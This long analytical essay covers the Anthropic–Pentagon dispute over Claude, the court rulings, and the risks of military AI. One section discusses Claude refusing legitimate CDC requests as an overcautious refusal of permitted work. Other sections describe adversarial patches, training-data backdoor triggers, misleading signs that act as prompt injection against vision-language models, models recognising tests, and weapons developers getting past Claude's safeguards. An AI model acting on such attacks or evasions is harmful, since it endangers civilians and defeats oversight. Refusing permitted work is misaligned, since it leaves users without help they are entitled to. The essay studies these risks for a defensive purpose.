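The government changed its argument during the case. On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic might well shut Claude off during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from updates. The government's lawyers then argued that the danger was "model poisoning", meaning that Anthropic might hide something harmful in a future version. They conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other company's opaque model. Lin replied that the Pentagon tests each version and decides whether to install it, and that the government had produced no evidence that its tests would miss a hidden flaw.

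Testing is probably less reassuring than that suggests. A model may behave well because it has recognised the test, as the hacking exercises with Anthropic's models showed, and a developer could train a flaw to appear only in rare circumstances. But someone at any AI company could do the same, so the danger is a good reason to test every supplier's models more thoroughly and a weak reason to ban a single supplier.

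### What Anthropic could enforce

The evidence that Anthropic had no kill switch also shows how little it could do to enforce its two exceptions. Anthropic can't see the prompts, so it wouldn't know if a contractor had connected Claude to an armed drone. Even if it did know, it couldn't stop the drone by shutting the model down. Lin calls the usage policy for Pentagon work "a purely contractual limit". If the Pentagon broke it, Anthropic could sue or refuse to supply the next version, but it might learn of the breach only from a newspaper, after people had been killed.

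An incident before the ban suggests how hard it would be to find out why a developer is concerned about a military use of its model. An Anthropic executive commented to a software vendor on the use of Claude in a military operation. Michael thought the comment questioned whether the use was proper. Lin found nothing in the record to show whether the executive was worried about the law, morality or Claude's ability to do the job. Anthropic took no action to stop the operation, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that the company had no objection.

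Michael nevertheless cited the episode in his memo as the last step in Anthropic's growing hostility. The D.C. Circuit majority treated it as a dispute over whether the contract allowed the operation, one that left the Pentagon unsure that Claude "would perform as needed and intended". A supplier that can't see how its customers use a product has to ask them whether they are keeping to the contract, and the contract will offer very little protection if they treat the question as a threat.

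The Pentagon also had a fair complaint. According to Michael, Anthropic proposed in December 2025 that officers could call the company in real time for permission to make an exception to a red line. Lin describes this as an offer to permit exceptions, and Anthropic may well have meant it as a concession, but to an officer it would look like asking a company's permission to fight. Nobody in the position of the Patriot crew in Kuwait could wait for the company to answer a call. A flat ban known in advance would at least be easier to plan around.

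### Refusals that come with the model

A trained refusal works without the developer having access to the deployed model or contact with the customer. It is already in the weights when the customer receives the model, and it takes effect whenever a prompt sufficiently resembles those the model was trained to refuse.

In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency. Lin doesn't describe the prompts, but a laboratory's questions about a dangerous germ can closely resemble a terrorist's. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix the problem, and nothing in the record indicates that the CDC suspected malice or even carelessness.

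Lin regarded this as a customer having the wrong version of the product. The D.C. Circuit majority took it more seriously, pointing out that Anthropic's restrictions had blocked government tasks "on more than one occasion". Lin is right that this was nothing like sabotage. But the CDC's staff discovered the limits when Claude refused to help them, and soldiers might make the same discovery during a battle. In a passage quoted by Reuters, the majority described this sort of failure as "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

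That concern remains even though Anthropic lacks access, so it is a better argument for the Pentagon than the kill switch was. Testing couldn't remove the concern entirely either, because a refusal may depend on how somebody words a request, and nobody can try every wording.

Still, the concern has little to do with the disputed clause. Deleting two bans from the contract would not have changed Claude's weights, so the model would have kept refusing the same requests even if Anthropic had signed. Other companies also train their models to refuse some requests, so the Pentagon would have to check for unwanted refusals in any model it bought.

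The majority could reply that Anthropic's position was evidence of what it might do next, since a company that would give up a $200 million contract over autonomous weapons might train its next model to refuse to control them. Lin gave this too little weight. The government had told her it was worried that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract allowed, and she took this as an admission that accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have saved the company. But people who sign a promise are usually more likely to keep it than people who refuse to sign, even when nobody can check.

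### The rulings side by side

Lawfare explained that Anthropic had to bring two cases because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. Lin dealt with one law, along with the orders Trump and Hegseth had issued on social media. Challenges under the other law go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit.

| | Judge Lin, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
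| What the court reviewed | Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | The designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Was Anthropic a supply-chain risk? | No, because the law is about covert sabotage, and Anthropic disagreed openly | Yes, the Pentagon had ample support for thinking so |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish Anthropic for public criticism, which breached the First Amendment | Because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential |
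| Was the procedure fair? | No, Anthropic had no chance to respond before the ban | Yes, Anthropic had prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision |
| Result | For Anthropic on nearly every claim | For the Pentagon, by two votes to one |

The wording of the laws explains some of the difference. The law before Lin covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national-security system. The law before the D.C. Circuit covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation to deny or disrupt its use. An American company that openly turns down a contract term hardly looks like an adversary subverting a system. But it is a person, and training a model to refuse a task might count as manipulating its design to deny a use.

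That reading may be too broad, because every manufacturer decides what its product won't do. A lorry maker that fits a speed limiter has also designed the lorry to deny a use. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, when Congress's own words describe different threats. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, supported Anthropic in the case, but contractors do have reason to wonder which of their own design choices might now count as a risk.

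The laws also explain part of the disagreement over procedure. The law before the D.C. Circuit lets the defense secretary delay notice when national security is urgently at stake. Anthropic could then object afterwards, and the Pentagon reaffirmed its decision on 3 June (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*). Lin saw no urgency and thought that asking Anthropic first would have cleared up the Pentagon's mistake about the kill switch.

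The two courts disagree about the motive. Michael's memo offers some support for each view, because he wrote that the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on its terms and rose again when it began acting in a "hostile manner through the press". Lin found that the government had not shown that the Pentagon would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly. Michael's memo was dated one working day after Hegseth announced the result. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

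Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act is also hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage, since it would be reckless to force an unwilling company to supply a model it might tamper with. His conduct makes more sense if he wanted Claude without the restrictions and was using every means of pressure he had.

An army can badly want a product and still reasonably decide that it can't depend on that product under the terms offered. That could justify removing Claude from the Pentagon's systems, which the department could have done by ordinary means. It doesn't justify a ban at agencies with no part in national security, or the order to the boot maker, which the government's lawyers admitted Hegseth had no legal authority to give.

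The judges in Washington were reluctant to overrule a defense secretary in wartime. When they refused in April to suspend the designation, they weighed a contained financial risk to one company against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Judges Katsas and Rao questioned at the May hearing whether a court could second-guess Hegseth at all. Judge Karen Henderson called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*, 2026), and she dissented in September.

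It makes sense for a court to defer on predictions about which suppliers an army can rely on in a war, but less sense on a technical fact it can establish by taking evidence, such as whether a company can switch off a model on somebody else's computers.

Together, the rulings let the Pentagon bar Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it, while the rest of the government and the contractors' other business can still use it. That may change, because on 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Anthropic argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed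 pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

### Elected governments and careful makers

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The principle behind the accusation is sound. Voters can remove a president who fights a war badly or cruelly, but not the head of a software company. If every supplier wrote its own list of forbidden uses, a general might have to check each list before an operation. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of a system that missions depend on.

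Anthropic's position also rested on a sound principle, that a supplier may refuse to sell its product for uses it hasn't tested. A parachute maker that refuses to sell a parachute for untested loads isn't taking command of the airborne troops. Amodei told Michael that the proposed limits came from knowing the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". Language models answer questions about escalation erratically and will carry out attacks they describe as harmful, which suggests he was right to be cautious.

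This principle fits autonomous weapons better than surveillance. A maker knows more than its customers about how often a model fails, but it has no special knowledge of how much privacy Americans should have. Like any business, Anthropic may still refuse to sell a surveillance tool because it thinks the use is wrong, but it can't present that refusal as a report of a fault in the product. Even for weapons, the argument would no longer apply if a later model were reliable enough. The Pentagon does its own testing and might reach that conclusion before Anthropic did.

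The two principles can mostly coexist. A government's right to decide how to fight does not entitle it to every company's product, and it keeps that right when a company withholds one. Both sides more or less accepted this. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and Hegseth said he had plenty to choose from. Anthropic would have had something like a veto only if the Pentagon could not manage without Claude.

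A supplier's refusal is also an unreliable way to protect the people a weapon might kill, because it covers only that company's models and lasts only as long as the company keeps refusing. If Congress wrote the same limits into law, they would bind the Pentagon whichever model it bought, and elected representatives would have chosen them.

### What other suppliers accepted

Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon's other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. His January order required the "any lawful use" clause in all the department's AI contracts, so a company that wanted a new contract had to accept the clause or persuade him to make an exception. Lin doesn't say what any other supplier signed.

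She does mention OpenAI, which announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on "safety theater". His verdict deserves some caution because he was writing about a rival on the day it gained from his company's loss. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, supported Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit.

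If OpenAI's safety layer is a filter or a set of trained refusals, it could block a forbidden use even when nobody from the company was watching, which the contractual limits Anthropic was defending could not do. It could also refuse a lawful order in the middle of an operation. The D.C. Circuit majority upheld the ban on Anthropic partly because it feared such refusals.

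## Deception by opponents and misuse by others

Contracts and court rulings don't bind an enemy, who can change what a weapon attacks without access to its settings by altering what its sensors pick up, corrupting its training data or feeding it false information. Other people may copy the weapon or use a civilian AI model to help build their own.

### What the system senses

Armies have long hidden tanks under netting and put out dummies for the enemy to bomb, and the law of war allows both. Target-recognition software can also be fooled by disguises that would hardly fool a person, because it scores patterns of pixels, and some of the patterns it relies on mean nothing to people. For example, a printed design on a car roof can greatly lower the score for "vehicle", even though anyone looking at the picture would still recognize the car.

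*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) reports field tests with three cars, filmed from about 40 metres up and by a drone at about 60 metres. A printed sheet of roughly 1.2 by 0.8 metres on a car's roof cut the detection software's average score for the car to between 20% and 75% of its usual level. The table of field results cites a 2022 paper by Du and colleagues, so the footage is probably several years old. The software was also an old model, and the sheets' designers had full knowledge of it, including its weights.

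The threshold determines whether such a fall hides the car. A car that normally scored 0.9 would score between 0.18 and 0.67, so at a threshold of 0.6 it would usually go undetected. The weapon's owner could lower the threshold to detect it again, but that would also flag more civilian vehicles, so the enemy's camouflage might put more civilians at risk.

A newer experiment had much less success. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, stuck printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed each with and without its decal, at distances that imitate a drone's view. In the 21 pairs that matched the heights they had simulated, the decal never hid the vehicle. This doesn't prove that the decals are useless. If a decal works with probability p, the chance of 21 failures in a row is:

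(1 − p)²¹

This falls to 5% when p is 13.3%, so the photographs count strongly only against success rates above that. The simulation had predicted 12.1%.

The simulations also show that the decal's success depends heavily on the viewpoint. Against one model that outlines vehicles, it succeeded in 69% of cases from 19 to 30 metres up but in only 4% from 50 to 63 metres. Against four models that draw a box around each vehicle, it succeeded in 3% to 7% of cases, and any object of that size on the vehicle would have accounted for at least half of those successes.

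### What the system learned

These experiments tried to hide vehicles. The opposite error, a false detection, is worse for civilians. An opponent who can tamper with training data may be able to cause it by planting a hidden trigger, a mark that the model learns to associate with a particular label. According to *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, such a model performs normally until the trigger appears. Ordinary tests don't contain the trigger, so they may not reveal the problem.

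Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier's simple scoring formula adds up the measurements from a picture of a family car to z = −3, which gives a score of about 0.05 for "military truck". If corrupted training data has put a weight of 6 on a trigger mark, the same car with that mark gets z = 3 and a score of about 0.95.

Armies are exposed to tampered training data because they seldom have enough images of their own and increasingly start from public images and models trained by others. Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDetect*, tested this danger at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, with 1,456 images of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks. They put a mark on some of the training images, labelled the vehicles in them as military trucks, and measured how often the mark later made a model give that label wrongly.

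The trigger worked in up to 52% of cases when 40% of the training images were altered, but in at most 10% when 20% were altered. The most successful attack also lowered the model's overall score on unmarked images from 94 to about 72 out of 100, which testers would probably notice. Models often mislabelled unmarked vehicles about as frequently as marked ones, so some of the trigger's apparent success came from bad labels. All the tests were digital, and none involved filming a real marked vehicle.

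An opponent would therefore struggle to plant this particular trigger unnoticed, at least in a collection this small. The attack that Liezenga and colleagues adapted had worked better on a larger set of everyday photographs, succeeding in 76% of cases when 30% of the images were altered. Even a failed trigger could help an enemy who only wanted to disgrace the weapon's owner, because a model that misidentifies family cars as military trucks will kill civilians whether or not their cars have the trigger mark on the roof.

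### What the system is told

Opponents can mislead language models with ordinary text. A model receives its user's instructions and the material it is working on in much the same form, so it may treat a sentence in a document, or on a sign in a photograph, as an order. A soldier who saw "Turn back" on a poster in an enemy town would probably realize that the enemy had put it there.

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested misleading signs on vision-language models, which take in images as well as text. In simulation, the signs succeeded in up to 95.5% of tests of a system that tracks objects from the air, and in up to 72.8% of tests in which a drone had to choose a place for an emergency landing. On a real robotic vehicle, they succeeded at least 87% of the time. These are the best results, from signs the researchers refined by trial and error. But the researchers didn't need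 access to the models' weights, and the signs worked on average more than 70% of the time in cases they weren't designed for.

A weapon can't ignore every sign, because some mark hospitals and schools. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) describes software that checks a sign against the rest of the scene. In the paper's driving examples, a model without this check turned right because of an advertisement in one case and drove past a "Road Closed" sign in another. In a simulated drone landing, the software compared a misleading message with the people visible in the picture, rejected the message and picked a safe place to land.

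An opponent can also plant false reports, an old tactic that headquarters staff are supposed to guard against by asking where each report came from. In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models 136 written scenarios based on wars since 1945. They scored each model's plans from 0 to 1 on choice of targets, use of forces, timing and protection of friendly troops.

The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.84 with full information and 0.74 when 40% of the information was missing. When conflicting reports from apparently credible sources replaced that 40%, its score fell to 0.48. The models tended to follow one report and ignore the others, so an enemy who planted a single plausible false report would have a fair chance of shaping the plan.

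Step-by-step reasoning raised the plans' scores by only 0.02 on average, and Li and colleagues didn't test whether it helped against false reports. Three of the nine models also served as the judges, using checklists that military lawyers had written. This is a bigger problem for ranking the models against each other than for measuring how far a single model's score fell. No human officers took the test, so it can't show whether a human staff would have coped better.

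### One mistake in every copy

People fall for decoys and lies too, and some deceptions target both people and machines. *VFACamou* (2026) presents wearable camouflage designed to deceive both human observers and drone reconnaissance software, and reports tests on eight recognition models. Soldiers with the same training can also make the same mistakes. For example, another Patriot crew in Kuwait might well have shot down the same Tornado.

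Soldiers differ from one another more than copies of a program do. Suppose each of three officers has a one in ten chance of mistaking a dummy for a real rocket launcher. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is one in 1,000. Three copies of a model with the same error rate will normally give the same answer when shown the same picture, so the chance that all three are wrong stays at about one in ten. For real officers who work together, the chance falls somewhere between these figures. A headquarters that treated agreement among three identical programs as confirmation would be relying on one program's answer.

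In the field, two drones rarely see exactly the same picture, which limits how widely a single trick will work. Shrestha and colleagues designed a separate decal for each of 24 simulated images, and every decal succeeded on its own image. A single decal meant for all vehicles and heights succeeded on only ten of the 24. Even that lower success rate would be very useful to an enemy if it held against every drone of a certain type.

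A deceived machine may also report high confidence. The marked family car scores 0.95 through the same calculation as a real truck, and the score does not show that somebody tampered with the training data. Raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.9 would not protect the people in the car. A lieutenant fooled by a dummy launcher may be just as confident, but he may also wonder why the enemy left it in the open.

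### How far testing, extra sensors and updates help

Testing would probably have caught the crude version of the training attack, because it made the model so much worse. To catch subtler versions, an army can screen the images before training on them. Liezenga and colleagues built a screening tool that redraws each image and checks for parts that come out badly, as planted marks tend to. Given one altered and one clean image from the military set, it would rate the altered one as more suspicious about 94% of the time. That is a good result for a simple tool, but half of the test images were altered. Where altered images are rare, most of its alarms could be false, for the same reason that most of the people a weapon flags can be civilians.

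Extra sensors should help, since a printed pattern that misleads an ordinary camera may not mislead a thermal one, but none of these studies measured how much. The benefit also depends on what the enemy is trying to do. Suppose a weapon attacks only if two sensors agree, and an opponent can fool each sensor 20% of the time, independently. To make the weapon attack a harmless object, the opponent must fool both, which works 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. To hide a tank, the opponent needs to fool only one, which works 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36% of the time. Requiring agreement therefore helps protect civilians but makes tanks easier to hide, and a commander whose weapons keep missing enemy tanks may be tempted to drop the requirement.

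Using identical copies is an advantage once engineers have corrected a flaw, because they can send the correction to every weapon of that type. Warning thousands of soldiers about a new kind of dummy takes much longer, and some of them will forget. But engineers can't correct the flaw until somebody notices the deception. The drones reportedly used near Bakhmut sent back no video, so if a sign or a painted roof had misled one of them, its operators might never have found out.

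All of this works best when there is time to look again. A headquarters can check a suspicious report against other sources before it plans a strike. A drone in the last seconds of an attack, with its radio jammed, has only its own sensors and what it learned before launch.

### Captured and copied systems

The cars in the field tests were relatively easy to hide because the designers of the sheets had the model. An enemy may get the model from a drone that failed to explode, just as investigators recovered code from the Russian drones in Zaporizhzhia. An army that loses a few drones should assume that the enemy is testing disguises against the drones' software.

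Thieves can also get the software without capturing a drone. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a hacking group whose methods and targets fitted Russian state espionage. The group stole a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the product was built. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports that Anthropic also accused Chinese AI firms of trying to extract and replicate Claude's capabilities. A rival that copies a model's abilities has no reason to copy its refusals, and the original developer's usage policy doesn't apply to the copy.

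### Attack drones written with a civilian model

Early in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare. From mid-May, a small group in Russia used Claude to write software for that purpose. Anthropic thinks they were freelancers with ties to a regional university who did both civilian and military work, and that they were not part of the state. They claimed to have funding from Russia's Ministry of Defence and other sources, but Anthropic couldn't verify this.

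The group was building a swarm of small exploding drones. Claude helped write the software that lets the drones share information, steers each one to its target by camera and gives the order to detonate. A small onboard language model was to decide whether to attack, observe or return to base. The system could select targets, including a class labelled "person", and detonate without anyone's approval. The developers had trained its recognition software on Ukrainian combat footage, sorted into "enemy" and "friendly". Anthropic mentions no category for civilians or for soldiers who are hors de combat.

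The developers tested the swarm in simulation and loaded code onto real circuit boards. Anthropic, the only source for the case, doesn't report that any of the drones flew or killed anyone. The company has an interest in looking vigilant, but it admits in the same account that several groups got weapons work past its safeguards, so the account is hardly promotional.

Using a small language model to decide when to attack is worrying in itself. The three smallest models that Li and colleagues tested, which can run on a laptop, gave lawful recommendations in only 31% to 38.5% of the situations where the law imposed a limit. Compressing them by storing each weight less precisely, so that they fit on cheaper hardware, cut this to between 7.5% and 14.5%. Their plans, already very poor, also got worse. Someone who only wants to save memory can therefore weaken a model's compliance with the law without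 meaning to. Anthropic doesn't name the model the Russian group used, which may have been better or worse than these.

### What a developer's limits can still do

Anthropic can investigate how people use the commercial version of Claude, but not how the Pentagon uses its copy. The company found the Russian group, banned its accounts and used what it learned to improve its safeguards. It did the same with a group in northern Yemen that was developing guided missiles and used Claude in place of human software engineers. Claude's safeguards blocked many of that group's requests, but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and went back to Claude within hours to find out what had gone wrong.

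The bans came too late to undo the work in either case. The Russian developers had been saving Claude's code into their own files, and the group in Yemen had already built simulation tools that ran without Claude. Such work is also hard to recognise early, because software that steers a drone towards a rocket launcher has much in common with software that steers one towards a stranded hiker. Eight of the nine accounts linked to the Russian group had done only ordinary freelance jobs.

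People whom one company turns away can go to another. A Chinese researcher who used Claude to build software for suppressing air defences, with a default scenario of 12 targets in Taiwan, was also running a separate model on a private network. In a case involving virus research, a platform used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse, and its operator was back within days of being banned.

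Anyone who downloads an openly released model can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't put them back. A developer's limits therefore bind only people who need that developer's service. They can still delay a weapons project, force it to use a weaker model or bring it to somebody's attention, and these effects matter most while the best models can't be downloaded. Such limits would not have protected anyone in Donetsk once the swarm was finished, because its software was meant to run on the drones, where Anthropic could not have switched it off.

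## Human approval, responsibility and international rules

Requiring a person to approve each attack may protect against erratic models, loose thresholds and enemy tricks. An officer looking at the image can ask why a rocket launcher is in a school playground. Armies that use AI to find targets often defend the practice by saying that people make the final decisions. How much protection this gives depends on what those people can see, how long they have to decide and what happens if they say no.

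### Asaro's principle

The philosopher Peter Asaro, who helped found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009, argues that nobody may legitimately give an automated process the authority to start using lethal force, however good the machines become. In his view, a human being must keep that authority and has a duty to make a considered and informed decision before taking a life. He bases this rule on the human right to life as well as on the law of war, and he would apply it to police and border guards too.

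Asaro's principle is about who has authority, unlike the argument that killers must act for the right reasons, which is about motives. Suppose a program could predict the verdicts of a country's best judges almost perfectly. Many people would still object if the state let it send defendants to prison without a judge, because they think a defendant is entitled to be heard by somebody who must consider his case. Asaro thinks due consideration matters at least as much when a life is at stake.

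Soldiers in battle get nothing like a hearing, though, and the law lets their enemies shoot them without considering each one. Asaro's principle would rule out most artillery if it required a decision about every individual. If it requires only a decision about whoever is in a trench now, a commander who sends an autonomous weapon against that trench for the next ten minutes seems to satisfy it too. Like the objection from reasons, the principle applies most clearly to weapons that search a wide area for a long time, because nobody has considered the people they kill even as a group.

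Such a rule could also lead to more civilian deaths if machines turned out to kill fewer civilians than soldiers do, so Heller objects to rules that ignore results. Asaro would rather spend the research money on helping people make better decisions. That approach suits a headquarters with an hour to decide, but it works poorly for a platoon under fire.

Asaro also recognises that an army could technically comply with his rule by having a poorly trained person press a button for each target on a list. Asaro thinks this person may be no better than an automaton, and that designing a system this way is itself irresponsible. He therefore treats human approval as necessary but not sufficient.

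### What the person needs

The campaign group Article 36 popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013 to exclude this kind of button-pressing. No treaty defines it, but its supporters usually want the person to have enough time and information, some understanding of the system and real power to refuse. The American standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", is looser. US officials have explained that the right level varies with the weapon and the situation, and that judgement over the use of force differs from control over the weapon.

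| | Meaningful human control, as supporters usually describe it | Appropriate human judgement, under the 2023 US directive |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Enough to think about this attack | No minimum |
| Information | Current facts about the target and the people nearby | Enough to expect the weapon to work lawfully where it is going |
| Understanding | How the system fails, and why it chose this target | Training and an interface that trained operators can follow |
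| Power to refuse | The person can reject or stop an attack | Procedures for switching functions off, but no approval of each attack |

The American standard and meaningful human control differ most in practice after launch. A commander can meet the American standard by choosing a suitable weapon, area and time limit, even if she never sees the person the weapon kills. Many supporters of meaningful human control would not accept that in a town.

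The United States opposes making human control a legal standard. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, American diplomats said at talks in 2025 that the term is new, that the law of war doesn't require it and that states interpret it in different ways. They wanted to spell out existing legal duties and practical measures instead. They are right that the term is vague, but the United States has built its own policy on the word "appropriate", which is at least as vague.

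### Experiments on automation bias

A person with the power to refuse may not use it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily, or to miss things because the machine gave no warning. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated it in 1999 with students who watched gauges in a simple flight simulator. Students whose computer alerted them to most events noticed 59% of the events it missed, while students without a computer noticed 97% of the same events.

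In 2024 Colin Holbrook and colleagues published two experiments that more closely resembled targeting. More than 500 people played the operator of an armed drone. They saw a quick series of images labelled as enemies or civilians, then classified one from memory and decided whether to fire. A robot then gave a random opinion, and they could change their minds. When the robot disagreed, people reversed their judgement in 58% of cases in the first experiment and 67% in the second.

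Suppose, with invented numbers, that an operator is right 70% of the time on her own and gives way in 60% of disagreements. When the robot disagrees at random, she ends up right this often:

0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.46, or 46%

The first term covers the cases where she was right and kept her judgement, and the second covers those where she was wrong and changed it. She was more accurate than chance on her own, but the advice has made her slightly less accurate than chance.

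Holbrook's task was deliberately hard, so it was sensible for people to doubt their memories and defer to a second opinion they believed was informed. The participants were also mainly students and online volunteers, and experience may help people use advice better. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with and without advice. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust it, those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew more.

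None of these experiments tested serving officers under the pressure of a real war, which might make the bias worse. Gault (2026), in *AI Is Already 'Amplifying the Destruction' of War*, quotes Laurent Gisel, a senior ICRC lawyer, as saying that people trust systems more when they are tired, stressed or in a hurry. Soldiers are often all three. This is an expert's opinion, not a measurement, but it fits the Patriot crews in Kuwait, whom the army had trained to react quickly and trust the system.

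Even a biased check can save lives. In the example of 1,000 people, the looser threshold flagged 49 civilians as fighters. A careful reviewer who caught 90% of these mistakes would leave about five civilians on the list, and a careless one who caught 40% would leave about 29. But the strict threshold flagged only about ten civilians before any review. An army that loosens the threshold because it expects reviewers to catch the mistakes could kill more civilians than one that keeps it strict and checks nothing.

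### A thousand targets in a day

The US military used AI tools in the 2026 war with Iran and has said that humans made the final decisions. Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, cites a Washington Post report that the military used Anthropic's chatbot to identify about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

The total of 1,000 targets alone doesn't show that anybody rushed. A single officer checking them all without a break would have had 86 seconds for each, but a headquarters has many officers, and 50 of them taking 20 targets apiece over a ten-hour shift could have spent half an hour on each. Identifying a target is also a separate step from approving or striking it, so some of the 1,000 may have waited days for a decision.

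An outsider would need to know how many people checked the targets, how long they took and whether they saw the original intelligence or only the software's summary to judge the military's statement. The report gives none of this information. The number of proposals that officers rejected would be especially useful. If 2% of the 1,000 proposals were mistaken, careful officers should have rejected about 20. If they rejected none, either the software was remarkably accurate or the officers questioned its proposals very little.

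The statement that humans made the final decisions shows who had the authority, which is the first thing to check under Asaro's principle, but not how well they used it. It would be true both of a headquarters where lawyers argued over each strike and of one where officers spent 20 seconds on each name, as a source said happened with Lavender.

Anthropic's usage policy allowed intelligence analysis but not lethal autonomous warfare, so whether a use was permitted depended partly on whether a human approved each target. Anthropic could not check whether that decision took an hour or a second.

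### The responsibility gap

When Ramos's platoon fired on the wrong location, he told his commander that the decision had been his. If an autonomous weapon makes the same mistake, there may be nobody in the same position. The philosopher Andreas Matthias named this problem the responsibility gap in 2004. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if that person could predict and control it well enough.
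2. A machine that learns may act on rules that neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control.
3. So nobody can fairly be held responsible for some of what it does.

Matthias thought that society would have to give up such machines or find some way of living with the gap.

In 2007, Robert Sparrow applied the problem to weapons by considering everyone who might be held responsible for a robot's war crime. The programmers may have warned the army that the machine could make mistakes, and the more it acts on what it has learned, the less they determine its choices. The commander gave the order, but blaming her becomes less fair as the weapon's choices become harder to predict. The machine can't be meaningfully punished, because it can't suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons is wrong, because fighting a war justly requires that somebody can be held responsible for the deaths.

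A natural reply is that the person who deploys the weapon is responsible for what it does. Someone who lets a dangerous dog loose in a park can't excuse himself by saying he didn't know whom it would bite. Similarly, if a commander knows she can't predict what a weapon will do, that is a reason to blame her for using it near civilians.

This reply works well when the commander knew the risk and had a choice, but not if her superiors told her that the weapon had passed every test and ordered her to use it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that is built to be crushed in a collision. The commander takes the blame for a system she had little control over, while the people who built and approved it escape blame. An officer who has 86 seconds to approve a target could easily be put in the same position.

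Criminal law leaves some of the responsibility gap open because most war crimes require intent or something close to it. A commander who took every reasonable care before a weapon malfunctioned is not a war criminal. The lawyer Rebecca Crootof has proposed that states should pay for serious violations caused by their autonomous weapons, even if no individual intended them. This would compensate victims' families and give states a reason to buy safer weapons, but there would still be no individual to blame. Ordinary weapons can also cause harm for which nobody deserves blame.

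Others would make developers liable, because developers know most about how a product fails and might test it more carefully if they risked paying damages. But a developer doesn't choose the town, the threshold or the hour of the attack, and may have no way of knowing them. American law also often protects contractors that build equipment to specifications the government has approved, provided they warned it of the dangers they knew about. Developers should at least answer for what they control, such as concealing a flaw or quoting an accuracy figure they knew would fall sharply where fighters are rare.

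### A setting changed months before a death

Suppose that in March a captain lowers a drone's threshold from 0.9 to 0.6 so that it will find more rocket crews in open desert. In September another unit uses the drone in a town without changing the setting. The drone kills the man with the drainpipe, who scored 0.62 and would have lived if the threshold had still been 0.9.

A strict reading of Matthias's first premise is too generous to the captain, because it would excuse her on the grounds that she could not have predicted this man's death. She changed the rate of mistakes, and she could have predicted that rate by estimating how many more civilians the new threshold would flag in a given population. Similarly, an engineer who halves a bridge's safety margin can foresee that somebody may be on it when it falls, even though he can't name them.

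How much blame she deserves depends on what she did next. If she recorded that the setting was for open desert only, and had the software require a new choice anywhere else, most of the responsibility passes to whoever overrode that limit in the town. If she told nobody, she keeps a large share. The September commander should have checked the threshold, unless his screen didn't display it, in which case some of the blame belongs to the people who designed or accepted the screen.

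Responsibility is harder to assign if several officers each made a small change to the settings, because each could honestly say that his own was minor. An army can prevent this by making one named person answer for the settings as a whole before each deployment. If an army keeps no log of changes, the resulting responsibility gap is the army's fault rather than a consequence of how machine learning works.

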